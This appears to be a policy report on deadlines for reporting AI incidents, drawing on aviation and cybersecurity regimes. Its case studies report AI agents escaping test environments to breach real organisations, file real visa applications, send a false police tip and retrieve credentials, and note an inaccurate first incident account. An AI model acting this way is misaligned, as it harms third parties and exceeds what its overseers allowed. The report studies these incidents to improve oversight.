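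The visa applications were mainly a failure of enforcement, and Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also introduced measures to detect and block these actions. In the company's tests, the measures stopped every reported case. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how they will handle new cases, because the company already knew about the ones it tested.

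The diagnosis indicates where to start looking but may not identify the root cause. Anthropic says many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and it is fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. Stronger controls could stop the next model from reaching a live form without changing its tendency to look for one.

Both diagnoses can also apply at once. In the invented case of the 14 office supply orders, the agent bought from real suppliers because an engineer had entered the wrong address. The agent followed its settings but went outside the limits the company had intended. Better controls would have kept real payment details off the test machine, but training the agent to be more obedient would not have helped.

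### Are vague limits too arbitrary to assess?

An implied limit is open to abuse because someone can define it after the event. A company can claim that there was a limit nobody had mentioned in order to blame its agent, or deny that any limit existed in order to avoid reporting.

OpenAI gives an example that is hard to classify. An agent processing an approved invoice comes across a subscription renewal. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop because the renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing supports its task and attempt the payment. Assessors could disagree about whether this breached an implied spending limit or was a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

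Counting only explicit limits would make the answers more consistent, but it would also excuse some of the worst behaviour, because operators do not think to write rules such as "do not apply for visas". NIST faces a similar problem when it measures how often models cheat in evaluations. It treats the evaluator's intent as decisive, whether or not the model understood it, so a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule. This works for judging whether a test result is valid, but it works less well in an incident report, where the evaluator may be an employee of the company under investigation and may recall the intent in a way that suits the company.

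The report should count implied limits, but label them as implied and give the evidence for each. For example, an entry might read "Implied: the test plan describes a practice form", which an authority can check. If two people assess the same log separately and disagree about a limit, the report should include both answers. The authority would then know which findings rest on written rules and which rest on judgement.

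Operators can also avoid much of the problem by listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. The federal practices recommend a strict *allowlist* for network access, so that an agent can reach only the addresses on the list. If the list had contained only the practice form's address, the State Department's website would have been off limits even though nobody had thought to prohibit it. Allowlists are harder to write for open-ended work, such as research across the web, and implied limits will matter most for that work.

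### Can developers draw the limits to suit themselves?

If a developer declares very wide limits, its system will rarely breach them. For example, if an agent's instructions allow it to "use any website needed to complete the task", filing a real visa application might count as staying within those limits. Under a definition of an incident based on breached controls, the developer would then have less to report.

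A developer that sets wide limits has authorised any harm that occurs within them, which should be awkward to explain to a regulator or a court. But the developer has to explain the harm only if someone finds out about it, so a law that required reports only when a system exceeded its limits would encourage developers to write loose ones. The duty to report should therefore also cover harm within the declared limits, as the harm-based definitions in EU and state law already do.

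Very narrow limits can be just as convenient for a developer that sells its system to others. If the instructions forbid nearly everything customers want to do, the developer can blame customers for whatever goes wrong. Under the EU's definitions, a system's intended purpose also depends on its advertising, so a developer can't easily promote a use and then disown it in the instructions. The developer of a high-risk system will also have to plan for foreseeable misuse once the postponed EU rules apply.

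For testing inside a company, the best safeguard is to set the limits in writing before the run. The agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before training, evaluation or deployment, and the operator could list the limits there. If the operator also sends a hash of that document to an outside timestamping service, nobody can secretly widen the limits after an incident. The hash doesn't show whether the limits were sensible. The agencies want independent auditors to assess operators' controls, and those auditors could also check the limits, preferably by comparing them with what the agent needs for its task.

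## When the deadline starts to run

An AI company can leave an incident unreported for months without missing a deadline, because reporting laws count from when somebody knows about the incident, not from when it happens. The time between an event and the report on it has three parts:

- *Detection* lasts from the event to the first sign of it, such as an alert or a call from a victim.
- *Recognition* lasts from the first sign to the judgement that the event is reportable.
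- *Filing* lasts from that judgement to the arrival of the initial report.

A deadline that starts when the company decides it has a reportable incident limits only how long the company can take to file. If the deadline starts at the first sign of an incident, it also limits how long recognition can take. Neither limits how long detection can take, and detection took longer than recognition and filing combined in every 2026 case with enough known dates to tell.

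### The starting point in each law

| Rule | The deadline counts from | Parts it limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of the serious incident | Filing and most of recognition |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the company's model was involved | Filing and some of recognition |
| SB 53 (California) | "Discovering" the critical safety incident | Filing; recognition only if a first sign counts as discovery |
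| RAISE Act (New York), as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred | Filing and most of recognition |
| RAISE Act, as the governor's office described it at signing | "Determining" that an incident occurred | Filing only |

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act also requires the developer to report immediately once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the developer becomes aware of the incident, even if it isn't yet certain of the cause. If someone has died, the developer must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days of becoming aware of the incident.

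The Act is less clear about what the developer has to be aware of. Suppose a hospital tells a software company on 1 March that a patient has died, and on 12 March an engineer realises that the company's dosing software may have contributed. The Act defines a serious incident partly by its link to an AI system, so the company could say that it became aware on 12 March and has until 22 March to report. An authority could argue that the company knew of the death on 1 March, in which case the report was already a day late when the engineer made the connection. The company's reading seems closer to the text, but it favours companies that are slow to ask whether their software played a part.

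California's law doesn't define "discover". A Mondaq guide for company lawyers advises companies to define it themselves, along with other undefined terms that trigger deadlines. A cautious company might start counting the 15 days from the first credible alert. Another might start when its lawyers finish their analysis, so its report could arrive weeks later.

The two descriptions of New York's law differ in a similar way. The word "determining" may be only a press office's paraphrase, and a company that is unsure should count from reasonable belief, which comes earlier. Illinois based its law on California's, but their deadlines may start at different times even though they define an incident similarly, so companies covered by both laws should check each one.

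OpenAI has its own timetable for telling the public about misaligned behaviour. It promises to publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to a government email quoted by Information Age. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. There are security reasons for withholding details of a weakness that someone else has yet to fix. Only OpenAI knows when an incident became ready for disclosure, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise.

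### Whose knowledge counts

Different people in a company learn of an incident at different times. Suppose an engineer sees a strange entry in a log on Friday 6 November and tells her manager on Wednesday 11 November, and a company lawyer decides on Monday 16 November that the event is reportable. A 72-hour deadline would expire on 9, 14 or 19 November, depending on whose knowledge counts.

The deadline would more fairly start when anyone whose job includes running or monitoring the system has good reason to suspect an incident, whether or not that person knows the law. In this example, that would probably be Friday if the entry showed that the agent was on a stranger's server, and Wednesday if nobody understood the entry until the manager saw it. Starting from the engineer's first glance would be harsh if the entry meant nothing to her, while waiting for the lawyer's decision would let the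 company choose its own starting date.

An automated monitor can flag an event that no human looks at. In the Philadelphia case, the police's own filter marked the false tip as spam, but it would be odd to say that the police had discovered an AI incident. But a company shouldn't be able to delay its deadline by leaving alerts unread. One solution is to treat the company as knowing about a serious alert after a fixed time, such as 24 hours, even if no one has opened it. The law would have to set a minimum severity for these alerts, since monitors produce many false alarms.

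A testing contractor can learn of an incident before the developer does. The security company Irregular ran the tests in which Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. The four disclosed their incidents separately, with Google last, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. If only the developer's own knowledge counts, its deadline doesn't start until the contractor tells it. Developers should have to treat a testing contractor's knowledge as their own, or at least require the contractor to report any suspected incident to them within a day.

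Once a product is in use, its deployer, such as a hospital or bank, will usually see harm before the developer does. Article 73 starts the deadline when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The Commission's draft guidance, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises it, tells deployers to inform the developer within 24 hours. If the developer can't be reached or doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the developer's duties. The guidance counts the developer's 15 days from when the developer becomes aware, so "where applicable" probably refers to cases in which the deployer has taken over. If the deployer's awareness always started the deadline, a clinic that waited ten days before telling the developer would leave it only five days to report.

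Sometimes a developer cannot tell on its own whether an event is reportable. OpenAI's agents also used an exposed access key to query a reporting system of the Victorian health department. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it is unclear how much of the system's information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies. OpenAI therefore could not finish its assessment without asking the agency. In such cases, the developer should ask immediately and treat the question as the first notice.

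### The delays in 2026

Companies rarely publish when they judged an event reportable, so the table combines the time they took to recognize it with the time they took to file. Some of the notices went to the affected party or the public instead of an authority.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | First dated notice | Event to knowledge | Knowledge to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September, to Services Australia | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
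| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, to the police | 72 days | 9 days |
| Three companies (Google) | May | End of July | 18 September, to the public | 61 to 91 days | About 49 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July, to the public | 9 days from the start | 1 day |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Late July | Late July, to the public | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Days |
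| A fourth organisation (Anthropic) | January | No public date | 9 September, to the public | Unknown | Unknown; 7 to 8 months in total |

The gap in the Medicare case was 83 days, from the agent's entry into the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, to 10 September. The usual figure is 84 days because it starts from 18 June, the date in the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate heard on 15 September, once Services Australia had confirmed the weakness, so the first report to a cyber security authority came 88 days after the intrusion.

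OpenAI took extra weeks to prepare a detailed account, but the account was still inaccurate. Its email of 10 September said that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the statement that IT-Online relays, was published on 28 September and says that the model retrieved credentials, among other things. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

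The dates in the Philadelphia case come from a police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but nearly nine-tenths of that time passed before Anthropic detected the incident. On 9 October, two days after it told the police, Anthropic told the White House's Super Intelligence Force about various incidents it had discovered in late September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

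Google's dates are the least informative. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July, so the four months that TechRadar gives is the time until Google publicly confirmed the breaches, not until it learned of them. Google confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the three companies were aware, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a spokesperson said Google had also notified authorities. Neither statement includes a date for the notifications, so Google may have told everyone who needed to know within a day or only in September.

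Google knew what had happened but judged that it didn't need to disclose it publicly, because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem with the same contractor. The facts differed, because Claude reportedly carried on after recognising that the systems were real, but the two cases show how much the timing of disclosure depends on a company's own judgement.

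The Hugging Face breach had the shortest delay, nine days, largely because the victim noticed it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives 20 July as the date OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible. Victims seldom help this much, and two of the first three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The nine-day figure also depends on when the incident is considered to have begun. If it began when OpenAI's agents first broke out of their test environment, detection took months.

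Victims can also lose evidence during a long delay. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar says that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim told of an intrusion 83 days after it began would have a week to find and save its records from the first day.

### What a 72-hour rule would have changed

The next table compares two hypothetical rules. The first requires each developer to give notice within 72 hours of the date on which it is known to have learned of the incident. The second requires the developer to detect every incident within seven days, but assumes it then takes as long to give notice as it actually did. The seven-day limit is arbitrary and is used only to compare the effects.

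| Incident | Actual delay | Notice within 72 hours of knowledge | Detection within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 83 days | 54 + 3 = 57 days | 7 + 29 = 36 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 81 days | 72 + 3 = 75 days | 7 + 9 = 16 days |
| Gemini, until public confirmation | 110 to 140 days | 64 to 94 days | 7 + 49 = 56 days |
| Hugging Face | 10 days | 10 days | 7 + 1 = 8 days |

The 72-hour rule would have made a substantial difference in the Medicare case. Services Australia would have heard about the agent's intrusion by 15 August instead of 10 September, and the portal stayed online until 15 September. But the intrusion would still have been almost two months old by then. In Philadelphia, the rule would have saved six days out of 81, while detection within a week would have saved 65.

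The Gemini figures probably overstate the benefit, because a duty to tell an authority within 72 hours wouldn't have required Google to tell the public. If Google did notify the authorities promptly, the rule would have changed nothing. The rule could not have helped in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed its models' role a day after finding out.

All these savings assume that the deadline started to run when the developer first knew of the incident. If it had started only when the developer determined that the incident was reportable, OpenAI could have taken the same 29 days to report the Medicare intrusion and still met the deadline, by making that determination on 7 September and emailing three days later.

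### A duty to look

Any deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident gives it a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing what it described as billions of agent runs, and had to apologise to a parliament for what it found. A developer that never reviewed its old logs would have had nothing to report and missed no deadline. Hoefer adds that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew. Making the deadline stricter without requiring companies to look would give them more reason not to, because each discovery would bring more risk of a penalty.

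The most direct remedy is a duty to monitor, which OpenAI has asked California to adopt for training and evaluation. Events in July suggest that companies can do this. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own records, as Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports. Anthropic went through 141,006 test sessions, according to Reuters. Before the end of July, it had found and disclosed three intrusions, the earliest from April. They had gone unnoticed for up to four months mainly because nobody had looked for them.

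But a search misses incidents outside its scope. Anthropic's July review looked at cybersecurity tests, so it missed the false tip, which came from a different kind of test and surfaced in late September. The visa applications also surfaced then, and if PJ Media's dates for them are right, most had gone unnoticed for about 13 months.

A monitoring duty should therefore cover every run in which an agent can reach outside systems, whatever the test is for. The law could require the developer to scan each such run's outgoing traffic within a week and keep a record of the scan. An auditor could check that record, whereas a general duty to "monitor appropriately" would mostly lead to arguments about what was appropriate. No scan will catch everything, so the duty should be to scan properly, and a developer that does so but still misses an incident should not face a penalty.

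Another remedy is to start the deadline when the developer *should have known* about the incident, meaning when a reasonably careful company would have noticed it. Developers would then gain no extra time by failing to look for incidents. In the Philadelphia case, a careful developer would arguably have checked what its model was submitting to live web pages.

Even so, the standard makes a poor starting point for a deadline. Staff can't tell when their time began, because a court might later choose the day after the tip, the end of the week or the end of the test. It also puts companies at a disadvantage if they review their past activity. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times. If the time to report an incident from that month started when OpenAI should have noticed it, the report could be almost a year late by the time OpenAI found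 the incident, and the company would have a reason to keep quiet. It would be better to count the filing deadline from actual suspicion and use "should have known" only to decide whether the company failed in its separate duty to monitor.

Lawmakers could also limit how long a developer has to decide whether an event is reportable, for example to seven days from the first credible sign. If the developer still didn't know by then, it would file an initial report marked "undetermined". The Commission's draft guidance already works this way for critical infrastructure. Freshfields explains that a developer should submit an initial report even if it is unclear within the two-day deadline whether a disruption is irreversible. If OpenAI had had seven days to decide and three to file, its notice about the Medicare portal would have been due by 22 August, 19 days before it was sent.

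A cap would lead to more reports about events that turn out not to qualify, although the developer could withdraw them later with a reason. It would also tempt staff to delay writing down the first sign, since the written record would start the seven days. Automated alerts are harder to delay than an engineer's note because the monitor records the time itself. If scans ran on a fixed schedule, the authority could at least see when the developer should have had the evidence.

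## How aviation reports accidents and close calls

A plane crash is obvious without any monitoring, so aviation can require a report immediately. A near miss, or close call, is harder to learn about because the crew may be the only ones who noticed it. Aviation therefore has two reporting tracks. Accidents and the most serious incidents go straight to an investigator, while lesser events go to systems that are designed for learning and protect the people who report.

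### Immediate notice to an investigator

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and punishes violations. Part 830 of the federal transport regulations, eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), requires an aircraft's operator to notify the nearest NTSB office "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available" after an accident. An accident means that someone died or was seriously hurt, or that the aircraft was substantially damaged.

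The same duty covers a list of serious incidents, many of which may hurt nobody. They include a fire in flight, a pilot too ill to fly, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and a collision warning that the crew had to obey to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. Most of these are concrete events that a crew can recognise. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to judge whether a model's deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

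The first notice covers nine items, including the aircraft, the time, the position and the number of people killed or seriously injured. The operator gives only the information available and doesn't have to explain the cause. The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, with a statement from each crew member able to write one. For the listed incidents, the operator files a written report only if the NTSB asks for it.

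The NTSB requires prompt notice mainly to protect evidence. When it added certain engine failures to the list of reportable events in 2010, it said it had already lost critical evidence because of late notices, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2010). The operator must preserve the wreckage, recordings and all related records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, people may move wreckage only to free someone, prevent further damage or protect the public. The operator must also keep its internal memos about the event.

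Airliners carry flight recorders, which automatically store technical data and cockpit sound. Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (CSET, 2024) describes how the NTSB uses such records to find root causes. A voice recorder eventually records over its oldest sound, so evidence can still be lost. The FAA issued a safety alert about preserving these recordings on 1 July 2026 (PRISM, *SafetyWire*, 2026).

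### The European timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers *occurrences*, which are safety-related events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could if not corrected. These include near collisions, fuel problems, faulty repairs and accidents, which also go to investigators under a separate regulation. Reporting is mandatory for listed types of occurrence that may pose a significant risk, and voluntary for the rest.

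The duty to report falls first on individuals, including captains, air traffic controllers, ground staff, and the engineers who design or maintain aircraft. They normally report to their employer, which then reports to the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First report | The individual | 72 hours from becoming aware, except in exceptional circumstances |
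| Report to the authority | The organisation | As soon as possible, and within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Preliminary analysis | The organisation, if it finds an actual or potential safety risk | 30 days from the individual's report |
| Final analysis, where required | The organisation | In principle, three months from notification |

Giving each person a separate deadline largely settles whose knowledge starts the reporting period. In the earlier example, an engineer saw a strange log entry on Friday 6 November, and the company's lawyer decided on 16 November that the event was reportable. If the entry had shown the engineer that something was wrong, aviation's rule would have required her to report it by 9 November and the company to tell the authority by 12 November, regardless of when the lawyer decided.

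The regulation also requires every database entry to include a date in UTC, a narrative and a risk classification, in a format that the national databases share. Organisations can answer "unknown", but they should avoid doing so and supply the information later where possible. National authorities send the reports on to a central European database, so a fault that a mechanic finds in Portugal can lead to a check in Finland. Airlines can request information from that database, though they normally get anonymised or combined data about anything outside their own operations.

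### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

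The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, then asked the space agency NASA to handle the reports. A pilot has good reason not to confess a mistake to the agency that can suspend their licence. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else files a report, usually online.
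2. NASA records the date and time, and two analysts screen the report within five working days.
3. NASA refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. In both cases, it leaves the names in.
4. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA removes identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it.
5. Analysts select some reports for closer study and may telephone the reporter with questions.
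6. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, with a time stamp as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
7. The studied reports go into a public database without names, and NASA destroys the originals.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. However, after a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another alert, an FAA office found that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and arranged a correction.

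ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 per working day. By April 2026, it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, or about 120,000 a year. In February 2026, it received fewer reports, 8,846, and NASA issued 36 alerts, roughly one for every 250 reports. ASRS's experience suggests that near-miss reporting for AI could work even with a high volume of reports, although an agent's log takes much longer to read than a pilot's account.

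Pilots also have a selfish reason to file. The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence against them, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions are met:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence.
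- The FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

"Should have known" is vague, but that does less harm here than in a mandatory deadline, because a pilot who misses the 10 days loses the relief but commits no further offence.

The word "inadvertent" has caused more trouble. The law firm Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes conduct that was not deliberate but still did not qualify for the waiver. Judges can disagree too, as in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, where an appeals court reversed a decision denying a pilot the waiver and Judge Higginson dissented. Pilots have less reason to report if they need a lawyer to tell them whether the waiver applies.

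### Just culture

These protections are based on the principle of *just culture*. Under the EU regulation's definition, front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but they can still be held to account for gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts. Suppose a mechanic fits the wrong bolt because two boxes have nearly identical labels. She should not be punished, and if she reports the mistake, the airline can relabel the boxes before a colleague repeats it. A mechanic who skips an inspection and signs the form anyway could still be punished.

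In the EU, an employer may not penalise staff because of information about them in an occurrence report, and national databases may not contain names. Authorities may not use reports to assign blame. They also may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn about only from a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Victims can still sue under national law.

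According to the regulation's preamble, a person who had a duty to report an event and deliberately didn't should lose the protection and face penalties if someone else's report of that event names them.

### Has reporting made flying safer?

Incident reporting has probably made flying safer, but nobody has a good measure of how much. NASA says the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) played a considerable part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts distractions at critical stages of a flight, and in training that teaches crews to work together. Those are changes in practice rather than measured reductions in accidents, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Aircraft, training and traffic control have all improved over the system's 50 years, so a falling accident rate would not show how much reporting contributed.

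Accident totals for single years are even less useful, because one crash of a full airliner can kill more people than several smaller crashes. Fatal airliner accidents fell from 15 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but deaths, including people on the ground, rose from 271 to 453, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026).

The clearest evidence that shared reports can prevent accidents is still the case that led to ASRS. Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United crew had a near miss that revealed what the TWA crew needed to know. But this is a single case, known because it ended in disaster, so it doesn't show how often shared reports prevent accidents.

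Voluntary reports also can't show how often something happens. ASRS gets several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but NASA warns that these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. The people who file are not a random sample. In February 2026, pilots filed about 69% of reports and mechanics about 3%, but these shares are weak evidence about whether cockpits or workshops are more dangerous. The relief from penalties presumably attracts reports of rule violations in particular.

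Both a rise and a fall in the number of reports can be a good sign, so an authority shouldn't judge safety by how many it receives. When ASRS reports surged in 2023, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports to a US charter industry programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested safer flying and lower participation as possible explanations.

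The weak point of the accident track is publication. Investigators had released final reports on only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and about 41% of the fatal ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures in Airways. Some of the remaining investigations may be unfinished, but other airlines cannot learn from the findings until they are published.

### What AI can borrow

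The independent investigator is the part of aviation's system most worth copying for AI. An investigator that neither regulates the company nor works for it has less reason to protect an earlier decision. The NTSB can only recommend changes, so a regulator has to enforce them, and an investigator of AI incidents would need a similar regulator. Dixon and Frase's proposed AI investigation agency follows this model.

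Such an agency would need a legal right to the evidence. Plane wreckage is hard to hide, but an AI developer may hold the only logs of an incident that nobody else knows about. METR's investigators first received an incomplete set of transcripts even though OpenAI had let them in. Aviation's rule on custody would translate fairly easily to AI. A developer would have to preserve all the evidence, change the system only as far as needed to stop harm, and give the investigator a copy. This would be easier than in aviation in one respect, because a company can copy a log in minutes and keep working with the original.

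Lessons about a particular AI model will go out of date faster than lessons about an aircraft. Airlines fly many nearly identical aircraft for decades, so when a part cracks on one, every operator of that type knows where to look. A developer might replace a model before a three-month analysis is finished. Pustozerova and colleagues describe whether an incident with one agent generalises to others as an open research question. They also find that AI agents have no standard for security reports comparable to aviation's shared format.

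Lessons about a model's surroundings should last longer than lessons about a particular model. In 2026, models from four companies breached real systems during tests by the same contractor. If anyone had noticed the first breach and reported it promptly, the report might have warned the other three companies, as United's near miss might have warned TWA. Shared reports may therefore be more useful if they are grouped by test environment, permissions and contractor rather than by model name.

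Just culture is harder to transfer to AI. It protects people, and an AI agent has no licence that could be taken away. In the invented office-supplies case, the engineer who entered the real website's address resembles the mechanic with the wrong bolt, and protecting her would help the company learn about the mistake. But a company may have decided to leave real payment details on a test machine, perhaps to save time or money. Forgiving that decision is different from forgiving a slip, so a safe harbour for developers needs its own justification.

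AI laws could adopt the protection for individuals before that argument is settled. They could give engineers their own duty to report internally within 72 hours, forbid retaliation, and let them report directly to an outside body if the company does nothing. The laws would have to limit this duty to events that an engineer can recognise, as aviation's list of serious incidents mostly does.

AI incident reporting could also improve on aviation's statistics. NASA doesn't know how many altitude deviations go unreported, but an AI developer can scan every agent run in a month and publish the number of runs and the number of incidents found. Those two numbers would give an incident rate. The rate would leave out any incidents the scan missed, but an authority could check it by having someone else scan a random sample of the same logs.

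## How cybersecurity incidents are reported

Unlike a plane crash, a cyberattack may still be under way when the company files its first report, and the engineers who could explain the attack are busy trying to stop it. Cybersecurity regulators therefore require a brief warning within hours, a fuller notice within days and a final analysis about a month later.

### The stages under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 Directive applies to "essential and important entities", such as hospitals, power companies and cloud providers. They report to a national *CSIRT* (computer security incident response team), which helps organisations deal with attacks, or in some cases to another national authority. Article 23 of the directive, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these stages:

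| Stage | Due | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | Where applicable, whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether other countries could feel the effects |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Updates to the warning; a first assessment of severity and impact; indicators of compromise, where available |
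| Intermediate report | When the CSIRT or authority asks for one | Changes in the situation |
| Final report | One month after the incident notification | Detailed description, severity and impact; type of threat or likely root cause; measures taken and under way; any effects across borders |

*Indicators of compromise* are technical traces, such as an attacker's network address or the hash of a malicious file, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report instead, and sends the final report within a month of finishing its work on the incident.

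According to the directive's recital 102, reproduced in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, the early warning should contain only what the CSIRT needs to know about the incident and what the company needs to say to get help. Reporting should not take staff away from handling the incident. A company could meet the requirement with something like "An intruder has been in our billing system since at least 6 am. We suspect criminals. Customers in France may lose service."

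A company that reports early also gets help sooner. Where possible, the CSIRT must reply within 24 hours of the warning with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage.

An incident is *significant* if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to other people. The words "is capable of" in the text make this definition much broader than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers only actual harm. If an intruder gained the means to shut down a hospital's network but staff removed him in time, the hospital may still have to report the incident. Organisations can report lesser events and near misses voluntarily, and doing so can't create new obligations for them.

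NIS2 also provides that notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, though the company can still be fined for poor security that its report reveals. Failing to report a significant incident and giving false or grossly inaccurate information in a report both count as serious infringements. A company is therefore much safer admitting that it doesn't yet know something than guessing.

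### Products and banks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies the same stages to manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect the security of their products, and any vulnerability that an attacker is exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, both counted from when they become aware.

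The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the fuller notice. For an exploited vulnerability, it is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The second deadline makes sense because a manufacturer can't describe a repair it hasn't made, but it also seems to mean that a manufacturer that never fixes the flaw doesn't have to file a final report. An AI law that copied this rule would need an outer limit, since a developer might take months to train an unwanted behaviour out of a model, or might fail to.

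Manufacturers file all reports on one platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes each report to the right national CSIRT. The duty to report covers old products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. However, Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, and that manufacturers don't have to search their past products for problems. AI reporting laws have the same weakness, because they also depend on what the company knows.

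Banks, insurers and other financial companies follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2's reporting rules. Under DORA's detailed rules, a bank must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The 24-hour limit is close to the cap on decision time that would suit AI incidents, because the bank can't gain much by classifying slowly. But if the bank first classifies the incident as major after the 24 hours have passed, it still has four hours from then to report it.

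### What starts each deadline

Other rules set very different periods and count them from very different starting points, so the number of hours alone is a poor guide to how soon a report will arrive.

| Rule | The deadline counts from | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU, essential services) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours from awareness; one month after that notice |
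| Cyber Resilience Act (EU, products) | Awareness of a severe incident or exploited vulnerability | 24 hours | 72 hours from awareness; then a final report |
| DORA (EU, finance) | Classification as major, with a limit counted from awareness | 4 hours | 72 hours after the first report; one month after that |
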